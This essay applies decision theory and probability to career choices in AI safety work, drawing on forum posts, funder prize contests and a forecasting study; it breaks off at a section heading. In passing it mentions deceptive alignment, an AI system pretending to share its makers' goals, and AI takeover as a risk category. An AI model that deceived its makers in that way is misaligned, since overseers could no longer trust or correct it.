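# Deciding in advance what evidence would change one's work on AI

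## What an evidence trigger is

An evidence trigger is an observation that a person decides in advance will change what they work on. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), or are considering it, use triggers to decide when to start or stop that work, move to another line of research or leave an employer. Three terms recur in their discussions. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. *AI safety* is research and policy work to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its makers intend.

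### Shlegeris's list

A useful early example is *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, from November 2019. Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, took questions on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One reader asked what evidence would persuade him that further work on AI safety was unnecessary. He changed the question to what would persuade him that the work was of low value compared with other things. That is a better question for someone choosing a job, since work can be worth doing and still be less valuable than the alternatives. He listed the situations in which he would give AI safety less priority and, for each, what he could learn that would convince him he was in it.

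Two of the situations, he wrote, would each be "pretty obvious if it happened". In one, somebody has already built a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and the problem is moot. In the other, humans have lost their comparative advantage at safety research to AI systems or to emulations of human brains running on computers.

Shlegeris's most precise trigger is a less than 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. If he believed that, he wrote, he would probably not be working on AI safety. Evidence that AGI is a long way off, such as a big slowdown in machine learning, would suggest that something else might transform the world first. When a reader found the threshold surprising, Shlegeris explained that he expected radical change of some kind within a century and wanted to work on whichever change would matter first. The 30% is therefore not a general standard for when a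 risk deserves attention. Someone who expects no other radical change this century could sensibly keep working on AI safety at 10%, because little else competes for their time.

He had most trouble with the outcome the whole field is working towards, which is a clear plan for aligning even a superintelligent system, good enough that further work would not make it more competitive or easier to adopt. He did not know what evidence would convince him that such a plan existed, and compared this to becoming convinced that an operating system is secure. (Presumably the difficulty is that failing to find holes is only weak evidence that there are none.) He could imagine an elegant theory of intelligence with alignment built into it. He found this easier to imagine for "outer" alignment (choosing an objective that captures what people want) than for "inner" alignment (getting the trained system to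 adopt that objective). But he added that it is hard to know what kinds of knowledge could exist in a field.

So Shlegeris relied on other people's judgment. If Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought that alignment was solved, that would be enough for him to stop, though he admitted that the list favoured researchers he knew. This is reasonable for someone who cannot specify the evidence himself, but the circumstances of the people on the list can change. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 with a value of about $1.27 trillion, according to AFP's *“Dingue” de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He would have a much larger commercial interest in declaring alignment solved now than he would have had in 2019. Christiano had just gone on a podcast to warn about how soon AI might surpass human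 researchers, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. But Shlegeris asked for all four to agree, so one person with a commercial interest could not settle the matter alone.

The remaining entries are less specific. The world might do enough alignment research without his help, because the problem turns out to be easy, because companies have to solve it to build anything useful, or because early accidents frighten people in time. The evidence for that would be "some combination of developments" in AI and in alignment. Something else might turn out to be more important, such as risks of suffering on a huge scale, or "some kind of AI coordination thing".

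### Four parts, four kinds

Shlegeris could use some of these entries to decide when to stop, but not others, depending on which parts of a trigger they include. A trigger has an *observation*, which is something a person could see happen; a *threshold* for how much of it is enough; usually a *date* by which it must have happened or failed to happen; and an *action*, which is the change in work that follows.

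The 30% entry has a threshold and an action, the latter softened by "probably". Its fifty years belong to the forecast and give Shlegeris no deadline. It also lacks an outside observation: everything turns on his own estimate, and a person who does not want to change jobs can keep an estimate at 31% for a long time. The entry with the four names has an observation, a threshold and an action but no date. "Some combination of developments" leaves open everything except the action. To complete the timeline entry, a researcher might resolve that if a particular public forecast, on 1 January 2028, puts the chance of AGI by 2069 below 30%, they will hand over their projects and apply for other work by April. (The example is invented, and the choice of forecast would need care.)

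Companies face much the same demands. A reader of *A frontier AI company should shut down* asked under what conditions a company should shut down, how anyone would know those conditions had been met, and how anyone could know the company would follow through. The wording of a trigger cannot show whether a company or a person will follow through.

Triggers also differ in the action they prompt. A *start trigger* is for taking up a problem or a line of research, and a *stop trigger* is for giving one up. A *switch trigger* is for moving from one research direction to another. A *leave trigger* is for quitting an employer, though a researcher may continue the same work elsewhere. Nearly everything on Shlegeris's list is a stop trigger. He was already in the field, so he would see the relevant news without looking for it. Someone outside the field who relies on a start trigger has to arrange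 to hear the news.

The action a trigger calls for can be weak or strong. A comment on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that people who join a leading AI company should publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider reversing course, and "red lines", at which they have already promised to do so. Someone who reaches a yellow line still has to decide whether to reverse course.

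### Forecasts, review dates and open minds

A forecast gives the probability of an event, but not what the forecaster plans to do about it. The reader who questioned Shlegeris's 30% threshold for quitting put the chance of AGI within 50 years only a little above that figure, yet found it strange that anyone would quit at that point.

A review date is a set time to go over a plan, whatever has happened since the last review. *Making your plan and putting it into action*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends choosing an interval between reviews, typically 6 to 24 months. It also offers an alternative that is much closer to a trigger. Someone who wants an academic career could commit to reassessing that plan if they have not published a set number of papers by a set date. This rule has an observation, a threshold and a date, though its action, reassessment, is of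 the yellow kind. A trigger can fire at any time, whereas a review may come a year too late, but a trigger misses anything that nobody thought to list, which a review can pick up.

A general promise to stay open-minded is weaker than a trigger or a review date, because not even the person who made it can tell when they have broken it. Following it literally is also exhausting. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode on career mistakes lists "constantly considering other career options" as one of them. Someone with a trigger and a review date can get on with the work until either comes up.

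### Credence and likelihood ratio

Two ideas from probability help judge whether an observation would make a good trigger. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update on an observation, a person turns the credence into odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, and turns the result back into a probability.

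Suppose a researcher gives 20% credence, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a certain AI company would stop training a model if its own tests showed danger. The company then publishes a safety standard. The researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that a company that would act on such test results would publish one, and an 80% chance that a company that would not act on them would too, because publishing is easy and looks good. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so the credence rises from 20% to 22%. Suppose instead that the company halts a profitable training run for several months. If the researcher thinks the chance of this is 30% for the first kind of company and 3% for the second, the ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 4, and the credence rises to about 71%.

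The numbers are made up, but people in the field do argue this way. *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* calls a published standard "cheap talk", meaning that issuing it requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what a lab will do. An announcement can dominate the news for a week and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it a poor trigger. How far a credence must move to justify changing one's work is a separate calculation that depends on what the person would gain and lose by changing.

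### Why people write them down

The reason people give most often for deciding in advance is that it protects against motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing towards the conclusion one would like to reach. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* gives a first-person example. Its writer liked the effective altruism movement, felt anxious about the AI part of it, and noticed a fear of concluding that AI risk did not matter, and so "didn't really want to make up my mind". Money can push in the opposite direction. A commenter in *casebash's Shortform* worries that optimists about AI easily find financial opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds, and thinks this is harmful even where everyone is honest. Both accounts rest on introspection or suspicion rather than measurement, but motivated reasoning is familiar enough that the burden of proof seems to lie on anyone who claims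 to be immune.

Alexander Turner resigned as a research scientist at Google DeepMind after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that "I'll decide when I see it" does not qualify. He was criticizing Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had described the company's principles as weighing benefits against harms.

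Google's history, as Turner tells it, supports him only in part. In 2018 the company published a list of applications it would not pursue, and that year it dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract as a result. In February 2025 it removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and that the company had updated in response. Turner thinks the company talked itself out of a commitment, while a defender would say it had learned something. The 2018 text isn't enough to determine which of them is right. The same problem arises when a person rewrites a private trigger, except that nobody else is there to object.

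Another reason to decide in advance is to be ready to act. 80,000 Hours recommends an "A/B/Z plan": a best guess, some nearby alternatives, and a temporary fallback that pays the bills. It argues that people adapt more easily when they have worked out the alternatives ahead of time, and can take more risk when they know they will be all right. The commenter who proposed yellow and red lines similarly advises staff at AI companies to live well below their salary and keep enough friends outside the company that they can still leave. Those savings might matter more than the trigger. None of these writers tests whether writing the plan down changes what people do.

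People can also use triggers to show others where they stand. In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush describes suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party that staff at the leading companies should publish their personal red lines. The researcher replied that people would just paste in a standard statement that had no consequences. Lovkush half agreed and proposed that staff instead post every six months that they had reflected and decided to stay or leave. He still thinks employees worried about catastrophe owe the public some statement of their red lines. The researcher's objection seems right about vague statements but weaker against a statement with a threshold and a date, because outsiders can check it.

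### When events do not match the list

This has become more urgent because AI now changes much faster than careers do. In mid-November 2026 Zvi listed recent models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and Google, and thought superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Company policy can change as quickly. Turner dates the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic to late February 2026, and press reports of Google's own signed deal to late April. By contrast, 80,000 Hours says the stage of building skills and contacts most commonly falls between the ages of 24 and 34. More people are also building those skills and contacts. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

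Speed also adds to the main worry about triggers, which is that events may not match the list. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* objects that talk of red lines assumes a clear point at which to raise the alarm, while companies deploy AI continuously and in small steps. This objection applies even to the entries that Shlegeris thought would be obvious. AI systems could overtake human safety researchers at one task after another, over years, with no single day on which the change was obvious. A threshold helps because even an arbitrary one marks a definite point in a gradual change, but somebody has to guess where to set it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), writing about "tripwires" for AI companies, accepts this and describes a process in which companies make educated guesses and refine them over time. An individual who refines a trigger faces the same temptations that made the trigger seem necessary.

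Events can also occur that the list does not cover. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He told AFP that he would ideally like to do safety research but believes there is not enough time for it, and that the problem is now political rather than technical. Shlegeris's 30% trigger would not have covered this, because it applies when AGI looks remote, and Coxon turned away from technical research because he thinks very dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027. The closest entry on the 2019 list is about coordination, and Shlegeris named no evidence for that entry.

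## How strong the evidence must be to justify a switch

Evidence is strong enough to justify changing jobs when it moves a person's credence past the point where the other job becomes the better choice. That point depends on the value of each job and the downsides of moving between them. The arithmetic is simple, and one invented example can illustrate most of it.

### The break-even credence

Suppose an AI safety researcher is unsure whether the problem she works on is pressing. Her work does 10 units of good a year if the problem is pressing and none if it isn't. She could take another job that does 3 units of good a year in either case. If her credence that the problem is pressing is p, safety work does 10p units of good a year on average. The two jobs are worth the same when 10p = 3, so her *break-even credence* is 30%.

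The match with Shlegeris's 30% is a coincidence, since his figure was a probability of AGI. But good alternatives raise the threshold here, as they did for him. Each extra unit that the other job is worth adds ten percentage points to the break-even credence. If safety work did 2 units of good a year instead of zero when the problem was not pressing, perhaps by making ordinary software more reliable, the break-even credence would fall to 12.5%. So two people who disagree about whether to quit may agree about the risk but differ on what else they would do with their time. Nobody can measure these values precisely, but a researcher who has worked hard on her credence and guessed the 10 and the 3 would probably have done better to work on those two values.

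### Why there are two thresholds

Suppose the researcher would lose 6 units of value by changing jobs, through lost skills, lost contacts and months of being new. Spread over the ten years she expects to stay in the next job, that is 0.6 units a year. Leaving would then give her 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 units a year, so she should leave only if her credence is below 24%. A software engineer who already has the other job would lose the same amount by moving into safety work. He needs safety work to be worth at least 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 units a year, so he should enter only if his credence is above 36%.

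If their credence is between 24% and 36%, both should stay where they are. They could share a credence of 30%, agree about everything else, and still be right to do different work, because switching would lose each of them 6 units in the future. The calculation leaves out the years they have already worked, so staying isn't the mistake of clinging to a career because of past effort, though it can look like that or like an excuse for inertia.

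The gap between the two thresholds widens when there is less time to make up the loss from switching. Over five years, the thresholds are 18% for leaving safety work and 42% for entering it. Over two years, the loss comes to 3 units a year, so the researcher should never leave and the engineer should enter only above 60%. On these figures, someone who expects the decisive events within two years has a reason to stay in whichever job they have now, unless the short time also makes a year of safety work worth more than 10 units, which it may well do.

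### From a threshold to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the researcher starts at a 50% probability that the problem is pressing, which is odds of 1 to 1. She would leave at 24%, which is odds of 24 to 76, or about 1 to 3.2. So her stop trigger has to be an observation at least 3.2 times as likely if the problem is not pressing as if it is.

Suppose an outside team spends a year trying to catch advanced AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and finds nothing. She thinks the chance of that result is 0.2 if the problem is pressing and 0.8 if it is not. Because the result is four times as likely if the problem is not pressing, her credence that it is pressing falls from 50% to 20%, which is low enough to trigger the switch. If she had put the chances at 0.4 and 0.8, the result would have been only twice as likely, and her credence would have fallen to 33%. That would not have been low enough, and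 she should have stayed in her current work.

The ratio the researcher needs depends heavily on her starting credence. From 80% she would need about 13, and from 90% about 29. The engineer, if he starts at 10%, should enter only on evidence about 5 times as likely if the problem is pressing as if it is not. Colleagues who agree exactly on what an experiment showed can therefore be right to react differently. A trigger also goes out of date when the starting credence changes. If other news raises the researcher's credence to 70% before the team reports, a null result will lower it only to 37%. She should then stay, but she would leave if she followed a trigger she wrote when she was at 50%.

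### What the test is worth

In this example, an observation that could change someone's career is worth only 0.2 units a year to them.

Without the test, the researcher stays in safety work, which is worth 5 units a year at 50% credence. With the test, there is a 50% chance that the team finds something. Her credence then rises to 80% and she stays, as she would have anyway, so she gains nothing from the test. There is also a 50% chance that the team finds nothing and her credence falls to 20%. Safety work is then worth 2 units a year and leaving is worth 2.4, so she gains 0.4 by leaving. The expected gain from the test is half of that, or 0.2 units a year.

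The gain is small because at 20% she is only just past her threshold. One time in five when the trigger fires, the problem is pressing and she has given up 10 units a year for 2.4. Those mistakes cancel most of what she gains the other four times. The switching cost also reduces the gain, since the test would be worth 0.5 units a year without it. A perfect test would be worth 1.2 units a year, and one with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 would be worth 0.95, nearly five times as much as hers. The weaker result with a ratio of 2 would be worth nothing to her because it would not change what she does.

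Over ten years, 0.2 units a year adds up to 2 units, which is about five months of her work at her present credence. If running the test herself would take longer than that, it isn't worth doing. Evidence that barely crosses a threshold is barely worth collecting, so it makes sense to look for observations with much higher likelihood ratios. Forecasters have tried to measure how much the answers to particular questions about AI would change people's views, and a later section covers their results.

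### The value of waiting

The thresholds so far assume that no more evidence is about to arrive. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a case where new information keeps arriving. A firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product changes at random. The firm does best to enter at a high price and leave at a low one. The costs of entering and leaving don't fully explain the gap, because the entry price is higher than running costs plus interest on the cost of entering, and the exit price is lower than running costs minus interest on the cost of leaving. Dixit found a large gap even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

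The rest of the gap comes from the value of waiting. The lecture slides *TIØ 1* reproduce an example from Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will become either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now brings an average profit of $600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up makes $773 on average, even after discounting for the delay. It makes $173 more because it avoids owning a factory when widgets sell for $100.

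The engineer should also wait if his credence is 38%, just above his threshold of 36%, and the outside team will report in a year. By waiting, he gives up a year of safety work worth 3.8 units for work worth 3, a loss of 0.8. But there is a 57% chance that the team will find nothing and his credence will fall to 13%. If he had already moved, he would then want to move back, and he would have lost 6 units on each move. Avoiding that risk saves him an expected 6.9 units, which is more than the 0.8 he loses by waiting.

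Repeating the calculation at other credences shows that, with that report due in a year, the engineer should move at once only if his credence is above about 62%, and the researcher should leave at once only if hers is below about 10%. Expecting one piece of good evidence on a known date has widened the gap between the thresholds from 24–36% to 10–62%. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) concludes that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" under uncertainty. Dixit was explaining why firms tolerate losses for long periods before closing, but the point also holds for careers.

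This point is also dangerous, because another report is always due next year, and someone who does not want to move can wait for each one in turn and call it option value. The defence is to wait only when, as in the example, the result has a known date and could be strong enough to change the decision. A general expectation that things will be clearer in a year meets neither condition. If the engineer needs two years of training before he is useful, a year's delay may also lose much more than the 0.8 units in the example, which is the main difficulty with start triggers.

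### Adding up weak evidence

Most news about AI is too weak to fire a trigger by itself, but weak evidence accumulates. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so two observations with a ratio of 2 each take the researcher from 50% to 33% and then to 20%, the same probability she would have reached after the team's report. Someone who only asks whether each piece of news is enough by itself to justify changing jobs could keep answering no for years while the combined evidence passes the threshold.

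In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald described a rule for collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand what risks of error to accept, then keeps a running likelihood ratio and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. The investigator keeps taking observations until the running ratio reaches either an upper boundary, where one hypothesis is accepted, or a lower boundary, where the other is.

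Suppose that the researcher sees one worrying or comforting sign every three months. The sign is worrying with probability 2/3 if the problem is pressing and 1/3 if it is not, so each worrying sign doubles her odds that the problem is pressing and each comforting sign halves them. She decides to leave if the comforting signs ever lead by two, and to stop checking and stay if the worrying signs ever lead by three. Her boundaries are then likelihood ratios of 1/4 and 8. If she starts at 50%, these correspond to credences of 20% and 89%.

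The boundaries determine the error rates. Let a be the chance that she decides to stay when the problem is not pressing, and b the chance that she leaves when it is. Wald's equations give b = (1 − a)/4 and 1 − b = 8a, so a is about 10% and b about 23%. On average she needs four and a half signs to decide when the problem is not pressing, and between five and six when it is, so the decision takes a little over a year.

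If a 23% chance of walking away from a pressing problem seems too high, she can wait for a lead of four in either direction, which cuts both error rates to about 6%. That takes more than ten signs on average, or over two and a half years, and if the problem is not pressing, she will spend most of that time on work that does no good. Wald's method does not determine which rule is better, because that depends on what the two jobs are worth.

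Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other method with error rates as low as Wald's test needs fewer observations on average to reach a decision. The older approach is to fix the number of observations in advance and judge at the end, much like relying only on an annual review date. Wald's test often saves at least half the observations that approach needs, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

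One reason news about AI fits the method badly is that the signs are rarely independent. A company's safety standard, its chief executive's speech about it and a newspaper's praise for the speech are nearly a single observation. A researcher who gives each a ratio of 2 will multiply them to get 8, when the combined ratio should be near 2. She has to ask how much more likely the speech is under one hypothesis than the other, given that she has already seen the standard. If she gets these conditional ratios right, the limits on her error rates still hold, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes, but the formula for how long the test will take does not.

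The other trouble is that the truth may lie between the two hypotheses. If the problem is moderately pressing, some signs will favor each hypothesis, and the total can stay between the boundaries for a long time, sometimes longer than the fixed-number method would have taken. This seems to me the best statistical argument for putting a date on a trigger.

### Expecting to be persuaded later

Before the outside team reports, the researcher has a 50% chance of ending with a credence of 20% and a 50% chance of ending with one of 80%, which average to her present credence of 50%. This follows from a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. If a person reasons consistently, their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If the researcher were certain that the report would take her to 80%, she should already be at 80%.

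Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, applied this rule to the field in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried each time a better AI system came out, even when they had expected the improvement. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

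Carlsmith thinks people accept a forecast in the abstract while still expecting normal life at a gut level. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". Beforehand, this person puts the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a weighted average of 18%. After seeing a scary smart GPT-6, they would say 50%. If they had used that figure from the start, their overall credence would have been 42%. Someone could also profit from the inconsistency. The person would agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, since they expect to value the ticket at $20. Once GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they will value it at $50.

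In Carlsmith's version of the rule, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will multiply by x. A person at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If the chance of reaching 2% were higher than 50%, the average of their possible future credences would be above their current 1%, even if their credence fell to zero in every other case.

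This gives a quick check on any start trigger. If the engineer's credence is 10% and he would enter at 36%, the chance that he ever enters can be at most 10/36, or 28%. If he thinks the next big model will probably raise his credence to 36%, it should already be above 18%, half of 36%. The check also works on triggers that rely on experts. Carlsmith considers someone who puts the probability of doom below 0.1% until the argument for it appears in a journal like *Nature*. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

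Carlsmith shows that, contrary to a common reading, the rule allows people to predict which way they will probably change their mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. The small likely rise balances a small chance of a very large fall. In general, people should expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true, so a sceptic about AI risk should usually expect to worry less over time.

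Even that has exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile down. The chance of dying is 8%, but there is an 80% chance that the sign will be missing and the risk will rise to 10%. Then, most likely, the waterfall will turn out to be small. Somebody who thinks AGI is likely this century, and probably safe, is in a similar position. They can reasonably expect to grow more worried as AI advances, and to feel relieved only at the end. But the likely rise in the boat example is only from 8% to 10%. Anyone who jumps to 50% on finding no sign has either seen something surprising or started with the wrong estimate.

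An engineer can sensibly predict that he will cross his threshold and still not switch yet. Suppose his estimate is 34%, and he thinks there is a 90% chance that another year of steady progress will raise it to just under 38%, but that it will fall to zero if progress stalls. He will probably switch next year. He is already close to his threshold, and could use the year to save money and read.

All this assumes that the later self is the better judge. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self because it will have seen more, but he gives the example of a person with a fear of flying who knows that the plane will feel more dangerous once they are on it. That person shouldn't raise their estimate of the danger beforehand. The same goes for a researcher who suspects that two years at an AI company, with a large salary and likeable colleagues, would leave her less worried. If she thinks the salary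 would be the cause, she has a reason to write her trigger before she joins, but not to worry less now.

Carlsmith does not treat consistency as the goal. His own credence swings from day to day, and he warns against clinging to an old estimate merely because abandoning it would look irrational. Sometimes the old estimate was wrong, and it is best to say "oops". One commenter calculated that a consistent reasoner should assign a probability of less than half a percent to their estimate swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Many people's estimates do swing like that, and the gap between the two thresholds also keeps them from resigning every time they have a bad week.

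### Two funders ask to be persuaded

Individuals rarely publish their thresholds, but a funder did so in September 2022. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for published analysis that changed its views on AI. It said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The announcement gave the credences of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, and offered $500,000 to anyone who moved one of them to a stated threshold. The last column below, which is not part of the announcement, gives the likelihood ratio that each move would require.

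| Claim | Credence | Prize thresholds | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | 2.3 down, 3.1 up |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 2.3 down, 3.3 up |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 down |

These ratios are close to the 3.2 that the hypothetical researcher needs, so the fund was asking for good but not extraordinary evidence. To win $1.5 million, an entrant had to move either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75%, which would take ratios of roughly 6 to 17.

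The fund said it was rewarding only large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. One reader suggested paying in proportion to the size of the change. Another replied that moving a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving the whole way, because a small change affects few decisions and improves each only slightly. That estimate is plausible for a funder with many possible grants, some of which are always near the borderline, but it is too high for one person choosing between two jobs, for whom moving a tenth of the way is usually worth nothing.

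The table sets good thresholds but doesn't tie them to actions. The Future Fund said that crossing them would significantly alter its thinking, but not which grants it would stop or start. Its judges were also the people whose views the entries were meant to change. The fund admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so it planned to let a panel of forecasters with strong track records award further prizes. Several readers complained that they couldn't tell what the fund's cruxes were. Another pointed out that the rules left out some of the best arguments against its spending, such as the argument that AI risk is real but nobody can do much about it. In the invented example, accepting that argument would change the 10 but not the credence, and it could change the decision just as much as a new credence would.

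Nobody found out whether the thresholds would have worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy took over the idea and said in a preliminary notice (Open Philanthropy, 2022) that work posted after 23 September 2022 would be eligible, so that people who had started writing for the first competition could still enter. Its later rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) offered $225,000 across six prizes and dropped the thresholds. Two thirds of the score depended on how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

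Fixed thresholds would have been awkward because the judges disagreed so much. They all worked for one funder, yet their credences for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the two figures at which the Future Fund had said it would rethink its funding. Their credences for catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Disagreement this wide need not stop people from working together, but it suggests that credences alone did not decide what they worked on.

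The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the winners included an essay arguing that financial markets were not expecting AGI within 30 years. Another winning essay argued that the probability of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its makers' goals, was below 1% by default. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Schukraft stressed that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others. He did not report how much any judge's credence had changed, or name any grant that Open Philanthropy would now make differently.

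## Which evidence would tell the most

Evidence is most useful when it bears on something the decision depends on, and people are often unsure what that is. In a January 2020 talk to Stanford's effective altruism club, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris described a way to find out. At about 15 he had read an argument for AI risk online that he found compelling. The argument was that powerful AI would make the world very different, that nobody knows how to align it, and that almost any goal would lead it to kill everyone, so some people should work on the problem. He later decided that the argument was suggestive but had gaps, and that nothing in it showed where they were.

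His remedy is to write out every step of the argument and put a question mark beside any step that one can't defend. If a person believes a step only because clever friends believe it, they write that down too. They can then ask whether they would still do the same work if a given step were false. The argument he read as a teenager left out the step that his 30% trigger is based on, which is that AI will arrive before anything else that transforms the world.

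A good *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view or decision, also needs an answer that is in real doubt. Shlegeris's main objection to his own claim that AGI would be "a big deal" was that he hadn't mentioned the price. If an hour of human-level thinking cost $500,000, the world would hardly change, whereas at $10 an hour the effects would be "really, really wild". But he cited a rough estimate that renting as much computing power as a brain uses would cost about $6 an hour, and he would have been very surprised if AGI stayed too expensive to use. So although his argument depends on the price, he had little reason to organise his career around news of it.

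### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) searched for cruxes with 22 people in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

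The sceptics and the concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

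The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Another of the six had moved some probability from extinction to an AI "takeover", which is little reason for reassurance.

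Both groups could state the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Such projects rarely produce converts on other subjects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported that their own or their adversary's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

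### What an answer is worth

FRI and the participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, looking for events that people could observe by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their forecasts implied if the event didn't happen.

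FRI scored the answers by their *value of information*, which is how much a person expects an answer to change their credence, given how far each possible answer would move it and how likely that answer is. This measures only changes in belief. In the earlier example of the researcher and the outside team, the value of a test was instead the extra good the researcher could expect to do by acting on the result.

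In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She finds a crux, an event with a 20% chance of happening, that would lower her credence to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average of the two must equal her current 25%. The event is strong evidence against a catastrophe because it is about five times as likely in a world without one. But there is an 80% chance that it won't happen, and its absence is only weak evidence for a catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

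FRI's scores use a logarithmic scale, and its published figures match a standard calculation from information theory, which subtracts the average uncertainty after the answer from the uncertainty before it. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the initial credence of 25% has 0.81 bits. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering the credence to 6.2%, which has 0.34 bits, and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%, which has 0.88. The average weighted by those chances is 0.77 bits, so the answer removes about 0.04 of the 0.81 bits, or 5%. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.81 bits, so FRI describes this crux as having about 5% of the maximum possible value.

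The median score for a participant's single best question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. No question resolving by 2030 did nearly as well across a whole group. The highest median score for such a question was 2.4% in the concerned group and 1.2% among the sceptics. Some of this difference must be luck, because anyone who makes dozens of quick forecasts will give one question a high score by accident. But the difference also suggests that people should list their own cruxes before borrowing someone else's.

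### The best shared crux

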